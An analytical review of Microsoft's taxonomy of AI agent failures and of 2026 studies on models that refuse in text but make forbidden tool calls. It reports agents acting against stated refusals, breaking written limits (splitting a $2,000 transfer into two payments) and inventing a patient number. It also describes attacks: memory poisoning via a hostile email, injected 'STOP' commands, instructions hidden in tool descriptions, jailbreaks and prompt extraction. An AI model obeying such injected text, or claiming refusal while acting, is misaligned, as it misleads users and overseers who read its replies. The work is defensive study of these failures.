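Microsoft classifies memory poisoning as existing only because, as Bryan and colleagues note, a few earlier systems had memories. That label is harder to defend given the entry for agent compromise, which is classified as novel. In its scenario, an attacker persuades an agent to refuse all future requests, the agent's instructions change, and the next user gets a refusal. Both attacks leave an instruction behind for later, but agent compromise stores it in the agent's own directions instead of its memory. Moving the instruction from the directions to the memory would change the label from novel to existing.

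Classifying loss of data provenance as "existing" conflicts more directly with the definition. Bryan and colleagues give failures in communication between agents as their example of a "novel" failure. By that example, their scenario for lost provenance is novel, because the mark that identifies classified data disappears when agents communicate. "Existing" is still reasonable for the entry as a whole, since it also covers components other than agents, and ordinary software has long been able to lose such marks.

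Microsoft describes organizational knowledge loss as a subset of overreliance, an old concern about AI. Part of the description does require agents, because it mentions relationships breaking down when agents attend meetings and deal with each other on people's behalf. The bookkeeping scenario includes none of this. An entry about agents replacing contact between colleagues would have been easier to defend as novel.

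Bryan and colleagues call harmful text between agents "intra-agent RAI issues", where RAI stands for responsible AI. In their scenario, a user wants to know how a group of agents reached a decision and reads their raw messages, one of which contains harmful language that no filter removed. The route is new because it depends on agents sending each other messages. But the text comes from a model, and a chat product that showed users a model's unfiltered drafts could expose them to the same kind of language. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, separates failures in an agent's behaviour from cases where its text is the harm. Under that division, the language in the scenario counts as harmful text, whoever was meant to read it.

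The "novel" label is hardest to justify for unfair allocation. In Bryan and colleagues' example, an agent that manages calendars for people around the world favours those in the United States and leaves everyone else with worse working hours. They attribute this to bias in the model, yet bias is one of their two examples of an existing failure. A tester could ask the same model in chat to propose meeting times and see whom it favours. If the proposals show the same preference, the agent has inherited the bias, and the agentic layer adds only the ability to send the invitations.

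Some of the labels are doubtful, but agent flow manipulation is rightly called novel. In the scenario for it, an attacker gets one agent to end its message with the word "STOP", which the framework treats as a command to end the process, so the remaining agents never do their work. In a chat window, the same word would only be text. The failure is agent-specific on any reasonable test because it requires a framework that acts on the word.

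### The grid as a working tool

The labels look better when judged by the grid's purpose. Microsoft offers the grid to engineers who design agents, testers who probe them before launch, and people who manage risk in companies. They need to know which failures their current tests and controls don't cover, and none of them needs a theory of where failures come from.

For that purpose, the historical sense of "new" is a sensible choice. A company that has tested its chat assistant for hidden instructions in documents can extend those tests to an agent, but it is unlikely to have a test for one agent impersonating another. It can probably find methods somewhere for testing an "existing" failure, but may have to invent them for a "novel" one. Memory poisoning can count as existing in this sense, although most companies whose assistants had no memory would have no tests to extend.

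Wrong "novel" or "existing" labels also do little harm to anyone who works through the whole list. Microsoft now advises builders to ask whether each category can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it, and the answers don't depend on the label.

The labels do more harm when people use them to set priorities. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (Lemos, 2025) opens with the ten new classes of failure. It later quotes Pete Bryan, the taxonomy's lead author, who names agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, bypass of human approval and memory poisoning as the more immediate challenges. Three of those four are existing failures. The taxonomy describes indirect prompt injection as potentially the most significant failure for agents.

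Much of the activity in later Microsoft data is also familiar. According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, the company's 2026 Digital Defense Report covers 90 days of attacks on AI workloads in its Azure cloud. Malicious links routed through the output of models and tools made up 52% of the activity, attempts to get past a model's safeguards 16%, and abuse of tools and agents 12%. These categories don't match the taxonomy's, and the workloads may not all be agents, so we can't use the figures to rank the taxonomy's entries. But they suggest that a security team with a limited budget should not start with the newest failures.

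### The memory-poisoning test

The taxonomy's one experiment is the attack on the GPT-4o email assistant. Bryan and colleagues gave the assistant separate stores for facts, past events and procedures. It could reply to each incoming email, ignore it or notify its user. The test set had 30 emails, ten for each action, and the ten that called for a reply were all about internal code. The hostile email arrived before any of them.

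The attack at first succeeded in four of the ten relevant cases. The rate rose above 80% after the team changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the harness gives the model at the start) so that the assistant consulted its memory before every reply.

One can split the probability of a successful attack into two factors:

*P*(attack succeeds) = *P*(assistant checks memory) × *P*(it obeys what it finds, given that it checks)

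In the first round, the assistant checked its memory in four cases out of ten and obeyed the stored instruction in all four, so it obeyed in 40% of cases overall. In the second round, it checked every time and must have obeyed in more than 80% of cases. The change of prompt thus worked mainly by making the assistant check its memory more often. Once it had checked, its rate of obedience appears to have been high in both rounds, though the samples were small.

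Both rounds used the same model, so the rise is good evidence that the agentic layer affects how often the attack succeeds. Memory poisoning therefore has no single success rate against GPT-4o. Someone who tested the first version of the assistant and reported 40% would have badly underestimated the risk to a customer using the second.

Holding the model fixed does not rule it out as a cause of the failure, because the attack worked only if the model followed a stranger's instruction that it found in its notes. Bryan and colleagues didn't repeat the test with another model or report a run without memory. Without memory, the hostile email could presumably have affected only the session in which the assistant read it, which would make the attack an ordinary indirect prompt injection.

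The new prompt told the assistant to search its memory before replying and to save any new information relevant to the user's work. It also described searching as especially important for code infrastructure, which was the subject of all ten test emails. A general reminder to check memory might have raised the success rate by less.

The test was also small. For four successes in ten, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Any result above 80% on ten emails means nine or ten successes, unless the team repeated the round, which it does not mention. If we treat the two rounds as separate samples, we can use Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, to calculate the probability of a gap at least this large if the prompt made no difference. That probability is about 6% if the second round had nine successes and about 1% if it had ten. The finding that all six failed attacks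 involved an unchecked memory is more persuasive than either figure, because it explains why the new prompt had that effect.

Even a much larger test of this kind would cover only one model, one subject and one type of assistant, so it could not give a rate for agents in general.

In the test, the assistant often mentioned in its reply that it was forwarding the message, which would have alerted an attentive reader, but rewording the hostile email made the forwarding much harder to notice. The poisoned memory also had no noticeable effect on emails about other subjects, so routine checks of whether the assistant still did its job would have found nothing wrong.

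The experiment gives a further reason to doubt the label "existing". Bryan and colleagues stress that their assistant, unlike traditional retrieval systems, decided by itself what to store and when to look it up. This version of the attack relied on that difference, though older systems with memories may have been open to poisoning too. One remedy the team proposes is requiring outside validation before anything enters the memory.

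### The 2026 revision

One of Microsoft's four reasons for revising the taxonomy is the rapid spread of open-source agent frameworks. OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, gained over 336,000 stars on GitHub, and an early security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Its skills marketplace also contained 336 malicious plugins, some disguised as trading bots.

Another reason is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which became the usual way to connect models to outside tools. In 2025, the public register of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software. Companies also began to use computer-use agents, which operate programs through the screen as a person would. The first version had no entry for these agents. Finally, the red team could draw on twelve months of tests on deployed agents.

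The revision adds seven categories:

| Category | What happens | How Microsoft relates it to earlier failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool description or prompt template from outside carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Novel, because agents were the first to take in such text from outside registries |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal | Version 1.0 did not separate this well enough from agent compromise |
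| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims permissions it lacks, and the agent that assigns tasks believes it | Like the confused deputy, but brought about through language |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent | No meaningful precedent in version 1.0 |
| Session context contamination | Data planted early in a session skews later steps, and no single step sets off a safeguard | No comparison given |
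| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools | Version 1.0 covered compromised tools before these protocols became standard |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for human approval | Mostly embarrassing in single-turn chat, but useful to an attacker who targets an agent |

Supply chain compromise is the only one that the announcement expressly calls a novel failure mode. The reasoning is that an ordinary supply chain attack delivers malicious code, whereas this one delivers sentences and leaves the program unchanged. The difference matters to defenders because a scanner that looks for altered code will miss the attack. But a tool description is also outside text that the model reads and obeys, which is how the first version defined indirect prompt injection, an existing failure. The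 attack takes a new route, through a registry of tools, but exploits the same weakness in the model that Greshake and colleagues exploited in 2023, so whether it counts as new depends on how specifically one describes it.

Microsoft gives a different reason for treating visual attacks as new, which is that they have "no meaningful precedent in v1.0." This comparison with an earlier edition of the same document shows that the category is new to the catalogue. Elsewhere in the announcement, Microsoft makes the stronger claim that computer-use agents can be attacked in ways that have no analogue in earlier work on AI security. But one of its examples is an image containing an injected instruction, which any model that can read images could also encounter in chat.

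Capability disclosure, by contrast, is a clear case of amplification. A chatbot and an agent that reveal their instructions make the same mistake, but the agent's instructions may show an attacker which tools it has and what triggers a request for approval. In many of the red team's most damaging attacks, the testers first had to extract such details, which they could often do just by asking.

The additions also make it easier to count one event several times. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the description of a tool that an agent loads through MCP. This attack counts as supply chain compromise, MCP abuse and indirect prompt injection, and also as goal hijacking if the instruction gives the agent a new goal. The overlap is acceptable for a tester checking that nothing is missing, but it would spoil any comparison of how common the categories are.

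Microsoft says that the year of testing confirmed some of the first version's predictions and falsified others, but does not name the failed predictions in its announcement. It reports that testers exploited bypass of human approval most consistently, and that indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent and often occurred together. Bryan had picked out these three existing failures in 2025, so his judgement of what was urgent held up well.

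None of the ten novel failures from 2025 is named in these findings, but their absence doesn't show that the predictions were false. The announcement gives no number of tests or success rates, and a team that tests mostly single agents will seldom see one agent impersonate another. A year without a case also can't refute the claim that a failure is possible. Testing could refute a more specific claim, such as the first version's estimate that impersonating an agent is likely to do less damage than compromising one.

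Six of the seven new categories involve an attacker or an already compromised agent, and the seventh matters chiefly because it helps attackers. This focus is natural for a red team, but it leaves the safety half of the grid much as it was in 2025. Microsoft's head of security, Hayete Gallot, has since described a problem that the new categories don't cover. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* (October 2026) quotes Gallot as saying that agents will collude with each other to reach their objectives "without needing to be compromised".

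## Models that refuse in text but act through tools

Microsoft's taxonomy has no separate entry for an agent that tells its user it won't do something harmful and then does it anyway. This failure is a useful case for classification because the evidence for it is better than for most of the taxonomy's entries. Researchers have compared the same models with and without tools, tested several models in the same harness, and looked for a cause inside the models.

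### Refusing and acting in the same run

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often a model refuses in text and also takes the forbidden action. Two tests from 2024 had left this unanswered. In BrowserART, a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the requests to get past its safeguards, although the model refused them in chat. AgentHarm scored refusals and completed harm in the same runs, but didn't report how often they coincided.

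The GAP benchmark tests six frontier models in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, the model has four or five mock tools that return invented data, and a user asks it for something forbidden, such as patients' records. Some requests are plain, and others use known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to defeat a model's safeguards. Fixed rules determine whether a tool call is forbidden. Cartagena and Teixeira analysed 17,420 runs, including 3,887 with legitimate requests as a control.

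They also varied the system prompt. The neutral version tells the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety version adds an instruction to check whether an action is authorised before calling a tool, and the tool-encouraging version adds an instruction to call tools proactively. The table gives percentages of the roughly 750 harmful runs for each model and prompt.

| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging | Refusal plus forbidden call: neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
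|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

For five of the six models, refusing and making a forbidden call in the same run is fairly rare, mostly because a model that makes such a call seldom refuses. Someone who monitors an agent by reading its replies needs to know what share of refusals come with a forbidden call. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, that share was 79% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals) and 7% for Claude. The safety prompt reduced the range to between 1% (Claude) and 31% (DeepSeek).

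The wording of the system prompt greatly affected models' tool calls. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety prompt and 16% with the tool-encouraging one. DeepSeek, unusually, was safer with the tool-encouraging prompt. It called no tools in 35% of those runs, compared with 7% under the neutral prompt, and Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why.

Claude's high score also comes largely from not using tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of harmful runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11 to 24% of the time. The models therefore differ much more in how often they use tools than in how often they follow the rules when they do.

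Some of these runs may not contain a real contradiction. The benchmark scores the last reply, after the tool calls have finished, so a model may have looked up the records, seen what they were and then declined to pass them on. In that case the lookup is still a violation, but the refusal is a late correction. Of the 219 cases that remained under the safety prompt, 167 involved a single forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think a single call is hard to explain as exploration, but we would also expect a single call from a model that looks up the records and then decides not to share them.

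A later study, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), avoids this problem. It gave seven open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page. In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model refused in the same turn as it made the call, before it had seen the page. The share ranged from zero for one model to 47% for another.

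Some of the GAP transcripts are also hard to interpret as a change of mind. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply in place of a social security number while passing the real number to a tool. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was facing a jailbreak and would not go along with it. It still requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user was entitled to them. The controls blocked the requests, but the same reasoning would be dangerous in a system without such controls.

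The GAP benchmark gives the model tools in every run, so it doesn't show that tools change a model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues mistakenly describe GAP as posing each request once in chat and once with tools, which is the design of their own study.

### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful prompts form 384 sets of three. Each set contains the same underlying request written as a chat message, as an ordinary request to a model with tools, and as a more insistent request to a model with tools. Twenty rules check the details of each tool call, such as whether the approval number field is empty. The tool calls are never carried out.

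Their main measure is conditioned divergence, which considers only requests that the model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat whose tool version produces an unsafe call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

In chat, Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests (75.3%). With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of about 52%.

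Leaving out requests that the model accepted in chat prevents a generally permissive model from scoring badly for that reason alone. But the omitted requests are informative too, and we can recover them from the published rates:

| Model | Refused in chat, of 384 | Unsafe call with tools after a chat refusal | Unsafe call with tools without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 150 (52%) | 59 of 95 (62%) |
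| Mistral-7B | 167 | 48 (29%) | 88 of 217 (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 292 | 67 (23%) | 44 of 92 (48%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 243 | 32 (13%) | 34 of 141 (24%) |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 25 (10%) | 18 of 128 (14%) |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call after refusing in chat. Llama's rate was about half as high after a refusal, so a chat refusal is some evidence of how the model will act. For Qwen the difference was only ten percentage points, so a tester who had seen it refuse a request would know little about what it would do with tools.

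Conditioned divergence doesn't measure whether tools make a model worse overall, because it counts requests that went from a refusal to an unsafe call but not those that went the other way. In the table, Mistral failed to refuse 217 requests in chat but made unsafe calls for 136 of the 384 with tools. Gemma and Command R also had fewer failures with tools than in chat, and only Qwen and Llama had more. These totals are still hard to compare, because a model that answers a harmful request in prose counts as safe when it has tools.

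More insistent wording raised conditioned divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models. The system prompt mattered more. Replacing a neutral prompt with one that included explicit safety reminders lowered conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, and from 63% to a still high 39% for Qwen.

The main weakness of the study is that the chat prompts don't mention tools, while the others ask for particular tools by name. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording.

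A model may also refuse in chat because it has no means of doing what was asked. When asked in chat to send a student's academic history to a private email address, Llama replied, "I can't fulfill that request." This could mean that it objected to the request or that it had no way to send email. If a model refused only because it lacked the means, acting once it has a tool isn't a lapse in its principles.

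Finally, the five models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which is small compared with companies' current flagship models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a similar loss of refusals in models that process images as well as text, including proprietary models and models tuned for use as agents. The effect is therefore not confined to small open models, though an effect as large as the one Gupta and colleagues found may be.

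### Keeping the request fixed

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, removed most of the difference in wording by keeping the harmful requests from AgentHarm unchanged and varying only the system prompt, the tools shown and a short instruction on how to respond. They also separated refusals on safety grounds from replies that only said the model lacked the necessary tools.

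The pattern is clearest in Llama-3.1-8B. In plain chat, it refused 94% of the harmful requests. A system prompt that described it as an agent, with no tools attached, made no real difference (96%). When Rodríguez and colleagues showed it the tools but told it to answer in prose, refusals fell to 40%, or to 55% if the system prompt no longer urged it to call tools. When they told it to act, refusals fell to 10%.

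All eight models in the study refused less once they could see the tools, by 6 to 39 percentage points with the milder system prompt. The total drop from chat to an instruction to act ranged from 16 points for Gemma-4-12B to 84 for Llama-3.1-8B. The measurements still differ somewhat, since a judge model scored the chat replies, whereas with tools the researchers checked whether the model had called the relevant function. That difference alone is unlikely to explain an 84-point drop.

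Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Tool Specifications Matter* that merely seeing a tool affects refusal largely because of the format of the tool's description. Agents normally receive these descriptions as schemas, structured text that lists each tool's name, purpose and arguments in a fixed notation. In the paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent.

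Pan and colleagues then added the parts of the agent's prompt one at a time and measured, at each stage, how well the model's internal state separated harmful requests from benign ones. They used a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama's score fell from 0.93 in chat to 0.89 after they added instructions on using tools, and to 0.74 after they added the tool descriptions. Padding a chat prompt to the same length hardly lowered the score, so length was not the reason for the drop.

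Pan and colleagues then separated the meaning of the tool descriptions from their format. Rewriting the same information as plain text raised the score back to 0.89, while keeping the schema but replacing its words with nonsense raised it only to 0.78. Two other models showed the same pattern. If the descriptions had lowered the score by revealing that a harmful action was possible, the nonsense version should have helped more than the plain-text one. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to associate schemas with taking action, but they did not test that explanation.

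They tested a safeguard that shows the model a plain-text description while it judges whether a request is safe, and the usual tool schema only when it carries out an approved request. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 24% to 71%. The safeguard worked less well when the model could see the schema while judging, so the gain didn't come only from asking the model to think about safety first.

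### What happens inside the model

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations just before the reply, separately for harmful and benign chat requests, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference defines a direction in the space of activations, and they treat a new prompt's position along it as the model's refusal signal. Earlier work had found that removing such a direction can stop a chat model from refusing.

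When tools were present, the signal weakened in four of the five models and did not change significantly in Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. If we pick one prompt that led to an unsafe call and one that did not, the first has the weaker signal 76 to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

A correlation like this could arise without the signal influencing the call, so Gupta and colleagues ran the tool version of each prompt with the signal set to its value in the matching chat prompt. If the weak signal were the whole problem, this should have eliminated the unsafe calls. It eliminated only 13% of them in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It eliminated 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made unsafe calls on only 13% of prompts.

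When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call at all rather than a safe one. Of the calls the models still made, 80 to 96% were unsafe. Like the GAP results, this suggests that whether a model acts is largely separate from how carefully it acts. Strengthening the signal further did not help much, because the settings that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed most legitimate tool use or made the output incoherent.

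The signal may not represent refusal, at least in Qwen and Gemma. Removing a refusal signal should make a model refuse less, and this happened in Command R, Mistral and Llama. But in Qwen, which had the largest divergence, removing the signal raised the refusal rate in chat from 78% to 94%, and Gemma's rate rose too.

Rodríguez and colleagues similarly built a direction from harmful and benign requests, but interpret it as a measure of perceived harm. They found that a direction learned from chat still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones quite well when tools were present. Tools shifted the activations along this direction, but no more than along random directions. The drop that Gupta and colleagues observed may therefore be partly a side effect of a general change in the model's state.

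On this second account, the model still represents the request as harmful but refuses only at a higher level of harm. In chat, most models refused even the mildest harmful requests. With tools, they complied with requests at the same level of perceived harm and refused mainly the worst. A higher threshold would explain why restoring the harm signal to its chat level prevented so few unsafe calls. However, the two studies used different models and prompts, and nobody has tested both explanations on the same set.

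Cartagena and Teixeira propose a broader explanation, the dual pathway hypothesis. Safety training mostly rewards and penalises text, so it may not fully reach a partly separate process that selects tool calls. They argue this partly on the grounds that their safety prompt affected text more readily than calls, but their results don't support that claim. The prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models, by 42 points in GPT-5.2. The number of attempts stayed the same only under a separate intervention, software that blocked forbidden calls.

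### Li and Zhao's argument

If the trouble is a gap in training, better training might close it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that this is impossible in principle. Their argument has six steps:

1. The harm of a text lies in the text. Disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it.
2. A model can therefore learn to avoid harmful text from labelled examples, and refusing prevents the harm.
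3. The harm of an action lies in a relation. An action exceeds its authority when the authority it uses, auth(*a*), is not contained in the authority the user granted, *A*. It also matters whether the instruction came from the user or from an outsider.
4. Neither the grant nor the source of the instruction appears in the model's output, so nobody can tell from the output alone whether the action is harmful.
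5. The model doesn't find them in its input either.
6. No training on inputs and outputs can therefore make a model's actions safe, and something outside the model has to check them against the grant.

The third step explains why a refusal score is a poor measure of an agent. Suppose one agent deletes a file using access to a single folder, and another does the same job using access to the whole account. Neither refuses, so a test that records only refusals gives them the same score. Li and Zhao want separate measures of whether an agent did the task, stayed within its authority and resisted outside control.

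The contrast with text is less sharp than they make it, since the harm in a text can also depend on a relation that the words don't show. They list leaked secrets among the harms that lie in the output, but whether a sentence leaks a secret depends on who reads it. A doctor's summary of a patient's illness is harmless if the patient receives it but breaches confidentiality if a stranger does.

The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth. The command to delete user 7731 doesn't state who authorised the deletion, but the model may have read that before issuing the command. If the model's input includes the grant, then the input and the proposed action together determine whether auth(*a*) is contained in *A*, and a model can in principle learn to check this. If the input leaves out the grant, two situations that require different actions may look identical to the model, and no amount of training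 will make it get both right. Li and Zhao's conclusion holds only in the second case.

Operators can and do state in the input what an agent is authorized to do. For example, a system prompt may say that an agent can read invoices but not pay them. In the studies above, the lack of authority was often clear from the request. Missing information can't explain Gemma's failure on one of Gupta and colleagues' prompts, which asks for a patient's full record "without submitting an access request". Gemma replied that it could not do this and asked for the patient's number, then in the same turn made up a number and requested the record.

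Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested a written limit more directly. Their simulated bank forbids transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum into parts, and the model's prompt states both rules. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools and the same prompts, it broke them or tried to in 63% of ordinary cases, and in 85% of cases that described the transfer as something else, such as an internal correction. In one example, the model declined in chat to send $2,000 and cited the limit, while the agent sent two payments of $1,000.

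This experiment counts against Li and Zhao's fifth step, because the grant was in the input and the model could apply it in words. It also shows that putting the grant in the input isn't enough. With tools, Mistral 7B, the other model tested, kept to the limit in every ordinary case but broke it or tried to in 76% of the ambiguously worded ones. So a model can follow a written limit when it acts, though neither of these two did so reliably. Both are fairly old open-weight models, and each combination of model and case type had only 50 to 100 prompts.

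Li and Zhao's opening example supports the same conclusion. An instruction hidden in retrieved text asks an agent to delete a user account as part of a test. A model trained to resist prompt injection deletes the account in 78% of such attacks, whereas the same model without that training refuses. Li and Zhao reasonably take this as evidence that safety training can do harm. But the model refused without the training, so it must have had enough information to recognise that something was wrong. Li and Zhao even write that the training removed judgement the model already had, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such judgement cannot be in the weights.

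Their list of open problems includes how much of a user's authority an agent can infer and how much someone must declare. Anything someone can declare can also go into the prompt.

Even when the operator states the grant, most users never spell out what they allow, so the model has to guess. Li and Zhao report that models usually assume more power rather than less. One reason is that broad tools are easier to call, because they often need fewer details than narrow ones. An attacker can also write a false grant into a document, which could mislead the model but not an outside check like Mellafe Zuvic's.

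Even a model that learns to respect the limits of its authority most of the time therefore needs an outside check for the remaining cases. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on software that blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted those calls about as often as before, but their replies contained private data less often (by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt).

### A gap in the model or a property of the system

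Tools amplify this failure, but it isn't specific to agents, because models also go along with harmful requests in chat. The five models in Gupta and colleagues' study failed to refuse between 24% and 57% of harmful requests without any tools. Rodríguez and colleagues and Pan and colleagues found that models refuse the same requests less often when tools are present. An unsafe tool call does require a tool, but calling the failure agent-specific for that reason would be unhelpful, since every bad tool call would then count as a new kind of failure.

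The broader description also covers harm that a count of tool calls would miss. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it often answered from what it had learned in training, and 67% of its responses were harmful overall.

The amplification requires only one part of the agentic layer, a description of tools in the prompt. Rodríguez and colleagues saw refusals fall even when they told the model to answer in prose. Most of the description's effect on the model's internal state seems to come from its notation. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the model has a fault that is dormant in chat, and the tool description activates it.

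Conditioned divergence varied widely between models in the same minimal harness, which supports this diagnosis. Nawal and colleagues also kept the tool unchanged and fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers, none of which involved a tool. Harmful calls fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and all three still made at least 95% of legitimate calls.

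The same training impaired legitimate tool use to some degree in the other four models. Each result also comes from a single training run. The requests were harmful in themselves, such as instructions for making drugs, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the limits of its authority this way. But if refusals learned in text can carry over to tool calls, the loss of refusal is at least partly due to how models are trained.

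So this is mainly a gap in the model that tools expose. How the gap arose is unknown. Safety training may never have covered prompts with tools, or later training on tool use may have weakened refusals the model had already learned. Rodríguez and colleagues say their experiments can't identify the stage responsible. Changing how the harness describes its tools, as Pan and colleagues did, can partly compensate for the gap.

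## The same model in different harnesses

Tool descriptions are only a small part of a harness, which also gives the model its own instructions, splits up the task, selects what the model reads and determines when it stops. Researchers can find out how much of a failure rate is due to the harness by running the same model on the same questions in several harnesses and comparing the results.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models. Each model answered largely the same questions directly and through three harnesses. The first is a ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, a critic (the same model with different instructions) comments on a draft, which the model may then revise. In the third, map-reduce, the model breaks a question into sub-questions, answers each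 in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

The questions test for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks). They also test whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The table shows the share of safe answers with direct access to the model and the change in percentage points with each harness.

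| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
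| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

On average, ReAct and the critic made almost no difference. Both effects fall within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. But the ReAct result is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because that harness calls the model again only if the model uses a tool, which happened in 3,517 of 14,441 runs. In the other three quarters, the model answered once, much as it would have without a harness.

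The averages also hide large differences between models. Under map-reduce, the rate at which Opus resisted sycophancy fell from 49% to 32%, while Llama's rose from 11% to 30%, so the two changes almost cancel out in the average. Llama's gain may not be a real improvement, because a score of 11% has little room to fall and a harness that scrambled the answers would probably raise it.

### When a change of format looks like a change in safety

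Map-reduce lowered scores most on the questions about bias and misconceptions, which are multiple-choice. A typical bias question describes two people, asks which of them did something, and offers "the passage doesn't say" as one of the answers. The benchmark records only which answer the model picks.

Map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up the questions. Gringras checked 150 map-reduce runs and found options in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 sub-questions. The model answered most sub-questions as open questions, then had to choose an option based on those answers in the final call, which did include the options. Suppose one sub-answer discusses which of two people seems more likely. In the final call, the model may then pick the likelier person when the right answer was that the passage doesn't say. The benchmark records this as a biased answer,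 even though the model may be no more prejudiced than before.

To test this, Gringras restored the options in every sub-question for 200 of the questions on bias and misconceptions. Opus had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering about 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, while Llama, which had lost less, recovered nothing. Most of Opus's apparent decline in safety on these questions therefore came from the missing options, but more than half of GPT-5.2's remains unexplained.

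One might conclude that models simply look less safe when they answer open questions, but a separate experiment found the opposite. Five models answered 220 matched questions in both formats, this time without any splitting:

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

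Models looked safer in the open format, although they showed less knowledge. The problem with map-reduce is probably the conversion, since the model answers in one format and the benchmark scores the answer in another.

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones, so part of the gap could come from a lenient judge. These figures therefore don't show that models behave more safely when they answer freely. The format can also change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often in the multiple-choice version (57%, against 42% for Opus), while Opus did so most often in the open version (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2).

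Unreadable answers can also be scored as unsafe. Under map-reduce, the program could not read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers, and Gringras counted them as unsafe. Leaving them out reduces Opus's loss on those tests from 14.7 to 10.7 points. Counting them is reasonable for someone who relies on the system's output, but an unreadable answer is not evidence of bias.

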